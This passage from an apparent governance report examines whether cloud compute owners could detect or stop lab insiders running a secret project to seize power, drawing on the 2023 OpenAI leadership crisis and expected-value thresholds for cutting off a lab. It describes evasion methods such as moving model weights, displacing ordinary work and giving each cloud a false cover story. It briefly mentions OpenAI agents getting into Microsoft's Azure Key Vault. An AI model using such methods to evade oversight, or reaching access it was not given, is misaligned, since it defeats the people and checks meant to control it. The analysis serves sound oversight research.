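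Plotters could also use a short delay to move their model. A model made up of a trillion one-byte numbers takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send in about 13 minutes. A lab that serves customers from several clouds will already have a copy in each. Amazon could freeze the copy on its own machines, but not one on Google's. Plotters might need only 500 accelerators elsewhere to continue a small project.

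A large project would be much harder to move, because little frontier-scale capacity is unused. Anthropic is already short of machines, so it could not easily absorb the loss of a major supplier. If Amazon shut its large Indiana campus, insiders who needed 100,000 chips for a training run would have to take them from the lab's remaining work, and colleagues would notice.

A lab can occasionally find replacement capacity quickly. SpaceX promised Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1 within a month of their deal, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX could do this because it had already moved its own training to another site. A lab that had just lost Amazon's machines would need another supplier with a large cluster to spare, and that supplier would probably ask why Amazon had cut it off.

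## What did Microsoft's leverage achieve in the OpenAI crisis of November 2023?

When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft was the company's only supplier of computing power, and OpenAI had no quick way to switch to another. Microsoft helped bring Altman back within five days, mainly by offering jobs to him and his staff. There is no good evidence that it threatened to withhold computing power. This is the clearest known example of a compute owner affecting who runs a frontier lab, but Microsoft used its influence to help a chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

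Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman and Microsoft. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit. Many of the exhibits became public in January 2026, and witnesses testified that spring. GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 of the documents, cautioned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

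### From the firing to Altman's return

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested. Four directors voted to remove Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. On the evening of Thursday 16 November, they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

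On Friday, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. They learned of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman, who was told at noon Pacific time. Microsoft got no earlier warning, even though it had by then committed $13 billion to OpenAI and, according to the trial report by Piedmont Exedra (2026), had won the right to place 20 of its employees there.

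OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit that day, as did its head of research. On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea and asked him to call. At 8:25 that evening, a little over 32 hours after Altman was fired, Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith wrote that Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund it and support Altman in whatever way he needed.

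The board held out at first. On Sunday it decided against bringing Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees then wrote a letter calling on the board to resign. They threatened to leave for Microsoft and said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

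By Tuesday, Altman was negotiating over who would sit on a new board. OpenAI announced his return that night. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

### What Microsoft could use

Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a say in hiring or firing OpenAI's chief executive (Kahn, 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*), so Microsoft's influence had to come from what it supplied, owned and could offer.

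Microsoft's most obvious source of influence was compute. OpenAI had agreed to buy its computing power exclusively from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*. Kahn wrote that OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centers to train and run its models, and that a worldwide shortage of AI chips made it hard to switch providers. If Microsoft had cut off access, OpenAI could perhaps have sued, but its business would have suffered before a court heard the case.

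Microsoft also still owed OpenAI most of its $10 billion investment. The day after the firing, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that much of it would come in instalments of cloud computing instead of cash. Withholding an instalment could therefore have reduced OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022, and Kahn thought it might not survive without Microsoft's support.

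Microsoft could also have applied pressure more quietly, by withholding computing power it didn't owe OpenAI. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, estimated that Microsoft was going to give OpenAI far more computing power than their contract required, so it could have kept the surplus without breaking any promise. This was the two industry analysts' judgement, and they had not seen Microsoft make such a plan.

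Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology made breaking with the lab less risky. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and its coding service, GitHub, so it would normally have had good reason to avoid harming the lab. But Albergotti reported that Microsoft could keep running the existing models on its own servers if the partnership collapsed. According to Patel and Nishball, its rights included the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

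Microsoft's strongest formal power was a veto over "Major Decisions", which its 2019 agreement defined to include merging or dissolving OpenAI's profit-making company and changing OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed a majority vote of the company's limited partners (its investors), weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without its approval. But the veto didn't cover firing a chief executive.

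Finally, Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing them at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares that OpenAI had promised them. That was almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over four years, but much less than the $92 billion return that Smith had projected from the partnership in a January 2023 memo. GeekWire described the memo in its report on Nadella's testimony.

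### Did anyone threaten to withhold compute?

During the crisis, Kahn wrote that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power and its next payment unless the board restored Altman, but he did not report that Nadella had done so. Maginative's *Investors Push to Reinstate Altman as Backlash Intensifies Against OpenAI Board* relayed a Forbes report that some investors were coordinating with Microsoft to use its cloud credits, together with the employees' anger, as leverage. This is the closest thing to a report of an actual plan, but it is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't establish that anyone made the threat to the board.

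Microsoft's public statements suggested, at least on the surface, that it would keep supporting OpenAI. Within hours of the firing, Nadella said that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and full access to everything it needed. Patel and Nishball took this as a thinly veiled message that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI. Such a message would have worried the directors, but it was not a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing power. On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, assured staff that Microsoft was still fully committed to the partnership.

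Musk's lawyers accused Microsoft of controlling the nonprofit, so they had a strong reason to produce evidence of a threat at trial, but GeekWire's long account of the exhibits mentions none. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, quoting CNBC, reports that McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, recalled that Nadella wanted to restore things to how they had been. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. The two accounts are compatible, because he could have made his preference very clear without demanding anything.

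A spoken threat might have left no record. Nadella and Altman used texts partly to arrange phone calls, and Nadella also spoke with the directors himself. But a threat isn't needed to explain the board's reversal. Sutskever testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. If most of the staff had left, OpenAI could have collapsed even with all its computing power.

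Compute probably mattered less directly, by making the job offer credible. The researchers could threaten to leave because they had somewhere to continue their work. Altman and Brockman were already sketching out a new company on the night of the firing, and by Saturday they were reported to be pitching it to investors, according to a timeline by Fortune (2023). Patel and Nishball estimated that starting a new company would have set Altman and Brockman back by more than a year, and that the company would have struggled to get enough chips. At Microsoft, they could have used computing capacity intended for OpenAI, including a planned site in Arizona with more than 75,000 AI chips.

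### How Microsoft vetted the new directors

Microsoft's influence is clearest in text messages from Tuesday 21 November. In them, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith, none of whom had a formal role in choosing the board. The court later released the thread with most of the names restored.

Scott gave a "strong no", then a more emphatic one, to a board candidate whom GeekWire identified as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

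But Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. When Altman proposed Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, for the board, Smith called the choice too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could accept him too. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers joined the board.

Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but his account understates his influence. Altman would hardly have asked Microsoft's executives whether they could accept a director if he thought their answer didn't matter. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to stop it from blowing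 up.

Nadella also wanted to prevent another surprise. On 20 November he said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change, as Jones reported in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (2023). Microsoft then got an observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that it had confidence in the company's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

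### The board's reasons and Microsoft's

The board said in public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. That charge drew on a report Sutskever had written at other directors' request, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). Former directors testified that they removed him over his resistance to oversight and concerns about his honesty and candour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

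One of their examples was ChatGPT. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of its release in November 2022 from social media. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the release used existing technology, though he accepted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about it.

These complaints bear on insider risk, since a board can't restrain a chief executive if it doesn't know what he is doing. But the directors did not accuse Altman of diverting computing power or using OpenAI's models to gain power outside the company. Lightcap told staff on Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. His claim about safety is doubtful, because he was one of Altman's executives, not a director, and Sutskever's report did raise safety.

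On Sunday morning, Scott emailed colleagues Microsoft's best understanding of events. In the part of the email that Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. According to *Why Sam Altman was fired*, the rest of the email describes a fight over who got OpenAI's AI chips, personal resentments and a board that was not up to its job. So Microsoft knew of a dispute about the use of compute inside the lab, but saw it as an ordinary quarrel between research teams.

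Microsoft chose its side before it knew much about the board's case. Smith's message about the subsidiary came the evening before Scott's email, and Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. He told the court that a director should have called him in advance, described the board's conduct as "amateur city" and said jealousy might have played a part, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors made it easier for him to criticize them by saying so little.

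Nadella openly acknowledged commercial motives. He wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to keep Altman's team from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's AI company. He said in his deposition that hiring them was not his preference, but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. He also testified that he had wanted to help the board get control of its employees, California Insider reported. That aim is hard to reconcile with a public offer to employ the people who were defying the board.

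Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the nonprofit's purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found he had sued too late, without deciding whether his complaints were justified. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the court did not settle whether Microsoft had behaved improperly. Musk said he would appeal.

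### How much of this was Microsoft's doing?

Microsoft was one of several parties pressing for Sam Altman's return, so the outcome may make it look more powerful than it was. The board voted 4–0 to remove Altman as chief executive, and five days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were also working to reinstate him, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023). *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that some investors were considering going to court.

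The employees had reasons of their own. Many were loyal to Altman, and some had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer gave the employees a safe place to go, but few would have accepted it if they had been content to work for Shear. Microsoft's influence had also not prevented the firing or stopped the board from appointing Shear two days later.

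The direction in which Microsoft pushed is more certain. It helped restore an executive whom the board responsible for overseeing him had removed, and it had a say in who would oversee him next. That doesn't mean Microsoft would protect any head of OpenAI no matter what they did. Nadella was protecting an investment and a supply of technology, and nobody had given him evidence of misuse that might have outweighed those interests. But he also offered the jobs without waiting to find out whether there was any such evidence.

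### If the board had suspected a power grab

If the directors had fired Altman because they had found a secret project to seize power, the charge would have been much more serious than a lack of candour, and Microsoft might have refused to help him. But the directors would have had only about a day to persuade Nadella, because by Saturday evening he was ready to fund a new company for Altman. They could have shown Nadella their evidence before the firing, but then they would have had to trust him not to warn Altman, with whom he exchanged texts. In the actual crisis, the directors told Microsoft nothing until noon on Friday, which kept the firing secret but meant that Microsoft heard Altman's side first.

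The same speed could help a compute owner that decided to oppose a plot. Microsoft took little more than a day, on a weekend and without prior warning, to agree on a response that might cost $25 billion. Large companies can evidently move fast when their leaders think the business is in danger. But Microsoft was reacting to a public announcement. With a hidden project, it would first have had to notice signs of the project and work out what they meant.

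In 2023 OpenAI couldn't function without its researchers, so the board had to give way when they threatened to leave. If AI systems took over most of the research, a walkout would do less damage, and employees would be less able to force a board to reinstate a dismissed leader or to stop a leader who was abusing his position. The lab's computing supplier would keep its leverage in either case, provided the lab couldn't get computing power elsewhere. OpenAI has since signed contracts with several other suppliers.

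A compute owner could also undo a board's decision without restoring anyone to office. Patel and Nishball thought that Altman's team could have resumed its work inside Microsoft after a delay of at most four to six months, because Microsoft held the weights of OpenAI's models and controlled the machines. Altman would have needed hundreds of researchers to come with him, but a future chief executive whose research staff were mostly AI systems might need only the weights, the chips and a handful of colleagues. A compute owner that had rights to the models and believed the chief executive's account could supply the weights and the chips itself.

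## Would a compute owner want to act against insiders at its partner?

A compute owner that suspected a plot inside a lab might have to risk losing one of its largest customers to stop it. In 2023, Microsoft offered Sam Altman a job to protect its own business, before it knew why the board had fired him. Self-interest could also lead an owner to act against a plot, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle earn a lot from the labs' success and have less reason to look for wrongdoing there.

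### What an owner could lose by ignoring a plot

The simplest reason for a compute owner to act is to protect its own systems. When OpenAI's agents got into Microsoft's password store, Azure Key Vault, Microsoft had reason to care regardless of what the agents wanted. An owner can treat such an attack as an ordinary security problem, without accusing anyone of planning a coup. But plotters who only plan a political campaign or retrain a model don't threaten the owner's systems.

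Fear of lawsuits or prosecution might also motivate an owner to act, but it can have the opposite effect, because a supplier's liability for a customer's crime usually depends on what the supplier knew. An owner that investigates and then does nothing has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers may think it safer not to investigate.

Hospitals, banks and governments might leave a cloud company that had hosted a coup attempt. But they would have to find out about it first, and so would prosecutors. If the plot succeeded, the plotters might control the courts and could reward a supplier that had kept quiet. Lawsuits and lost customers therefore threaten an owner mainly if the plot fails.

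An owner with shares in the lab also has an investment to protect. This doesn't clearly favour a shutdown, because a scandal would hurt the share price whoever exposed it. An investor would do best if the lab's board quietly replaced the people responsible and the business carried on.

Rivalry could make an owner more suspicious of its partner. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models. According to its report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), at least one of them saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Such a company would want to know if its partner had a far stronger model than it admitted, because the partner might soon outgrow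 the partnership.

But a rival's accusation is easier to dismiss. If Google told Anthropic's directors that their chief executive was running a secret project, the directors might reasonably wonder whether Google wanted to disrupt a competitor. A compute owner that would profit from the disruption might also cut off the lab on very weak evidence.

### How much the owners depend on OpenAI and Anthropic

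OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators. This sum, which includes a share of OpenAI's revenue, was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion, which Microsoft might find hard to collect if it cut OpenAI off.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue may be rising. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, which would be 11% of that quarter's revenue. But dasTECHNO uses AI to help produce its articles, so this figure is less reliable than those in the annual report.

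Microsoft's future revenue depends much more heavily on OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's commercial backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay for work not yet delivered, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of a call with investors. The backlog was then $625 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, so OpenAI's part was about $281 billion.

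OpenAI's share has probably fallen a little since. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its backlog had grown by 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. The total backlog was $368 billion a year earlier, so other customers could account for at most $460 billion of the new total (368 × 1.25), leaving at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. If OpenAI's part was still $281 billion, its share was 41%. The total was $677 billion at the end of September, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

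Oracle probably has more to fear from losing OpenAI than Microsoft does. OpenAI has committed $300 billion to Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year, which is about two and a half times what it paid Microsoft last year. *Microsoft Q4 Sees 18% Growth and $392B RPOs Driving AI Infrastructure*, an article on the investment site Rallies, reports that Oracle has paid for the construction almost entirely with debt, though Oracle's own filings would be a better source. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have idle machines and would still owe interest. A compute owner that has borrowed to build for one customer may therefore be unable to afford to lose that customer.

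The size of their contracts gives a rougher idea of how much Amazon and CoreWeave depend on their AI partners. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, but Amazon also has a huge retail business and many other cloud customers. OpenAI's $22 billion contract with CoreWeave is much smaller but probably matters more to CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

Some compute owners also hold shares in the labs. Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* values the holding at $135 billion, based on the 27% share Microsoft held before other investors' money diluted it. Microsoft also reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in one quarter of 2026. By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to public reports that the FTC collected.

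Losing a lab might cost an owner less than these sums suggest, because the owner could rent the machines to someone else. One cloud company told the FTC that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. With AI chips as scarce as they were in 2026, an owner would probably find new customers quickly. But finding customers for a few thousand chips is much easier than replacing $60 billion a year.

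### The promise not to look

Cloud companies ask customers to put their most sensitive information on the companies' computers. If other customers heard that Microsoft had searched OpenAI's files on a suspicion, they might wonder whether it would search theirs too.

Microsoft's other customers are worth more to it than OpenAI is. Microsoft said that customers other than frontier labs provided nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue last year, or roughly $190 billion. If an overzealous investigation drove away one-eighth of that business, Microsoft would lose about as much revenue as if OpenAI had left.

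The same customers might also leave if Microsoft ignored a plot and the public found out. But they would probably forgive Microsoft more readily for missing a well-hidden project than for reading a customer's files without permission. An owner that cared about its reputation would therefore be much more willing to examine its own bills and network records than to open a lab's data.

### How sure would an owner have to be?

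The balance between these motives can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the misuse is real. Let C be what the owner would lose by wrongly cutting off the lab, and B the loss it would avoid by rightly doing so. A cut-off has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × B. The owner should therefore act if

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the owner should act once misuse is more likely than not. If B is nine times C, it should act once the probability of misuse passes 10%. In the earlier example of a program that flags suspicious jobs, an alert had only about a 0.9% chance of being real. An alert alone would justify a cut-off only if B were at least about 105 times C.

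The table applies this to Microsoft, using last year's revenue from OpenAI as a rough guide to C. The last column is for an alert that has passed a second, independent check as accurate as the first, which would raise the chance that it was real to about 47%.

| Cost of a wrongful cut-off | C | B needed after one alert | B needed after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of OpenAI's payments | $24.1 billion | $2.5 trillion | $27 billion |
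| Three months of payments | $6 billion | $630 billion | $6.7 billion |
| One day of payments | $66 million | $7 billion | $73 million |

The $2.5 trillion is about 70% of the value of Microsoft's publicly held shares at the end of 2025. Since a company can't lose more than it is worth, a single alert might never justify a permanent cut-off, however terrible the plot. A one-day suspension would need a far smaller B, but it could cost Microsoft more than a day's revenue if other customers lost confidence in the company or hospitals lost a service they relied on.

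These figures also show why an owner should usually investigate first. If B is $100 billion and C is $6 billion, the owner should cut off the lab only if misuse is at least 5.7% likely. One alert doesn't make misuse that likely, but ignoring it has an expected cost of about $940 million. Running the second check, and acting only if it confirms the alert, would reduce the expected cost to about $110 million. The check would therefore be worth up to $830 million, far more than a team of investigators would cost.

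This argument works only if the investigation produces new evidence, and questioning a chief executive who is plotting probably wouldn't produce any. A slow investigation would also be much less useful if the plot could do most of its damage within days.

### What investors are entitled to ask

Compute owners that invest in labs have sources of information that a company only renting out computing power lacks. FTC staff reviewed company documents submitted up to September 2024 and found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's leaders advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One person had served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

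Some employees of compute owners worked inside the partner company. At least one partnership allowed the two companies to exchange staff, who could spend most of their time with the other company's teams. One company called the exchange its "primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An embedded engineer might hear that nobody on the research team recognised a large computing job, a fact that power readings could never reveal. However, plotters would probably hide their project from anyone employed by another company.

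Cloud companies also received financial information, and one saw weekly revenue figures. Some learned what computing the lab expected to need. An owner could compare those forecasts with what the lab used and ask about any difference. Asking would seem like normal planning, so it might not alarm anyone.

The partnerships gave the cloud companies these rights for business purposes, and the rights mostly work through the lab's own leaders. Advance notice of decisions is little help if those leaders announce only the ones they want the owner to know about. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they couldn't use those shares to vote out its directors. The FTC combined or anonymised much of its evidence, and not every partnership included every right.

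Several partnerships gave cloud companies access to some of the labs' core technology, and sometimes the right to test or sell it. In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that its products could switch between AI models, so that "every model is substitutable". An owner in that position has less to lose by confronting its partner, though plotters might also find it a more useful ally.

### Harm to everyone else

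B includes only losses to the owner. Suppose that a successful plot would cost the public $10 trillion and the owner $100 billion. At a probability of 0.9%, the expected loss is about $90 billion for the public but only about $900 million for the owner. The public might therefore want the owner to suspend the lab immediately, even when waiting is in the owner's financial interest.

Harm to the public affects the owner's calculation only if someone makes the owner pay for it. A court could award damages, a regulator could impose a fine, or customers could leave. A law could also reduce C, for instance by protecting an owner from lawsuits when it suspends a customer in good faith.

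People who run companies don't always put business first. Amazon's executives would have to live under whatever government a coup produced, and some would want to stop it even if doing so badly hurt Amazon. An engineer might go to the police without waiting for the company's lawyers. But managers have a duty to look after the business, and if the evidence is ambiguous, they can easily persuade themselves that the lab's explanation is true.

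### What Microsoft was ready to sue over

In March 2026, Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026), which relays a Reuters account of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI had agreed to offer Frontier, its system for building and running AI agents, through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's contract required customers to reach OpenAI's models through Azure, its own cloud. Microsoft's executives thought the deal broke the spirit of that contract, if not its wording. A person familiar with the company's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it."

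Microsoft was willing to threaten its partner even though OpenAI made up a large part of its backlog. But this dispute was much easier to act on than a suspected power grab would be. Microsoft knew what its contract said, OpenAI had signed the Amazon deal openly, and the harm to Microsoft's business was obvious. A lawsuit would also have left OpenAI's machines running, and the report doesn't mention any threat to turn them off.

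The companies were already negotiating when the story appeared. CentrumXP reports that they changed their agreement in April to let OpenAI work with Amazon, while OpenAI remains committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft apparently preferred a new deal to a fight with its customer, even though it had a contract to rely on.

Cloud companies have also acted against customers over harm to other people, as Amazon did with Parler and Microsoft did with the Israeli intelligence unit. Both companies were under strong public pressure, and both customers were probably far less valuable than OpenAI. No compute owner is known to have cut off a customer that provided 7% of its revenue, let alone because of a private suspicion.

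### When the owner would share the gains

An owner might also expect to benefit from the plot. Suppose that the plot has a 10% chance of success, and that the owner would lose $100 billion if it failed and gain an amount G if it succeeded. The owner's expected loss from staying silent is then

0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × G

If G is more than $900 billion, the owner can expect to profit from staying silent. An owner with a 25% stake would gain that much if the plot added $3.6 trillion to the lab's value. That is an enormous sum, but people who seized a large country's government could direct a great deal of money to their own company.

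The owner wouldn't have to do much to help the insiders. A senior executive could tell a security team that the lab's project was confidential and the matter was closed. The team might never learn that there was a plot. The owner could help more actively by supplying extra machines that didn't appear on the lab's normal bills. An executive who had found evidence of the plot could also demand a reward for keeping quiet.

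Bringing in the compute owner would add risk for the plotters, because anyone they approached could report them. The owner's executives would also have to trust the plotters. Shares in a lab are valuable because courts protect shareholders' rights, so plotters who took control of the courts could make Microsoft's 25% stake worthless.

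## What is lost when a lab spreads its work over several clouds?

When a lab rents from several suppliers, no single supplier sees all its computing, and none can stop a small secret project by refusing to serve the lab. But more outsiders have a chance to notice something wrong, and people plotting inside the lab can no longer protect themselves by winning over one supplier. OpenAI had one supplier during its 2023 leadership crisis and has at least five now.

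### How OpenAI moved away from a single supplier

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". In January 2023, Microsoft (2023) confirmed that its Azure cloud would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, which let other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models.

Two years later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and got a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply it before going elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training.

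The right of first refusal ended in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) promised to buy more Azure services and kept its API exclusively on Azure, except for US national security customers. After OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. The partnership later led to a dispute.

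On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could offer all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft published the same terms. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products normally appear there first. The agreement changed where OpenAI could sell its products, but OpenAI was already using other suppliers. It had deals with AWS and Google Cloud (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

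Research and training were among the first kinds of work OpenAI could place outside Azure, and they are where insiders could most easily hide a secret project. Microsoft's exclusive role lasted longest in handling customers' requests, where a secret project would be less likely to run.

Microsoft may still have an advantage over newer suppliers because its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research. Those rights were to last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. OpenAI's examples of this research included models intended only for internal use. The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention the rights, but if Microsoft still has them, it has a reason to ask which models OpenAI is keeping to itself.

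### Anthropic's mix of clouds and chips

Anthropic has worked with both Amazon and Google since 2023, according to Anthropic and Constellation Research's *Anthropic to use Google Cloud TPUs as it diversifies capacity*. The company named Amazon its primary cloud and training partner in November 2024, as Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* reports, but kept using Google. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it trained and ran its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, choosing the best chip for each job.

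Anthropic has innocent reasons to move work between suppliers. If Amazon sees a training job disappear and Google sees one start, Anthropic may have moved the job because a new chip suits it better.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard it can be to connect events on different machines. In August 2025, a bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server, which made Claude's answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced work between servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. The figure peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's hosted service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

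Two other bugs were active at the same time, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic's engineers could examine all the platforms but didn't immediately connect the rise in complaints to the change on 29 August. Google, looking only at its own service, would have seen almost nothing. Customers complained about these accidental bugs, but a secret project might produce no complaints.

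### A fleet with four owners

Suppose the lab from the earlier examples rents 40% of its 500,000 accelerators from owner A, 30% from B, 20% from C and 10% from D. Insiders then double a secret research programme from 5,000 accelerators to 10,000. The table shows how much busier each owner's machines would become, assuming the lab had idle machines to use. The last column shows the effect of moving ordinary work that needs 10,000 accelerators from one cloud to another.

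| Owner | Accelerators | Extra secret work, if all four share it in proportion | Extra secret work, if this owner gets all of it | Ordinary work arriving from another cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 2,000 (1%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 10,000 (5%) |
| B | 150,000 | 1,500 (1%) | 5,000 (3.3%) | 10,000 (6.7%) |
| C | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| D | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 5,000 (10%) | 10,000 (20%) |

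An owner of the whole fleet would also see a rise of 1%, so spreading the work doesn't make the plot look smaller relative to each owner's machines. But that owner would know the work was new, because moving ordinary work between buildings would make one site busier and another quieter while the total stayed the same. Owner C, seeing its machines get 5% busier, can't tell whether the lab is doing more work or has moved some from B.

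If a lab split its work between two cloud owners, A and B, plotters inside the lab could mislead either one that asked about a puzzling job. They could tell A that the job was preparing data for a model on B's machines, and tell B that its job was preparing data for a model on A's. Neither owner could check the story from its own records.

If the lab had no idle machines, the insiders would have to displace other work, and even the total across the clouds would stay the same. Frontier labs often have no idle machines, so the four owners couldn't detect the plot just by adding up their measurements.

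### What one owner's refusal achieves

If A stopped serving the lab, the lab would still have 300,000 accelerators, thirty times as many as the doubled secret project needed. But A's refusal would badly damage the lab's ordinary business, and the lab's directors would want to know why A had refused.

A smaller supplier also has less to lose by refusing. The earlier rule for cutting off a lab, p > C ÷ (B + C), assumed that doing so would stop the plot. If it would do so only with probability s, the rule becomes

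p > C ÷ (s × B + C)

Suppose a justified cut-off avoids a loss (B) of $100 billion. If a sole supplier would lose $6 billion (C) from a wrongful cut-off, the threshold for the probability of misuse is 5.7%, as before. If the lab divides its spending equally among four suppliers, C falls to $1.5 billion for each. The threshold is then 1.5% if one supplier's refusal is certain to stop the plot, but about 13% if it has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. With a one-in-four chance, the smaller loss and the smaller chance of success cancel out, and the threshold is 5.7% again.

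This probably slightly understates an owner's reason to refuse. Part of B is the blame an owner would face for having hosted a coup attempt, and an owner that refused could avoid some of it even if the plot continued on another company's machines.

### More witnesses, and fewer ways to buy silence

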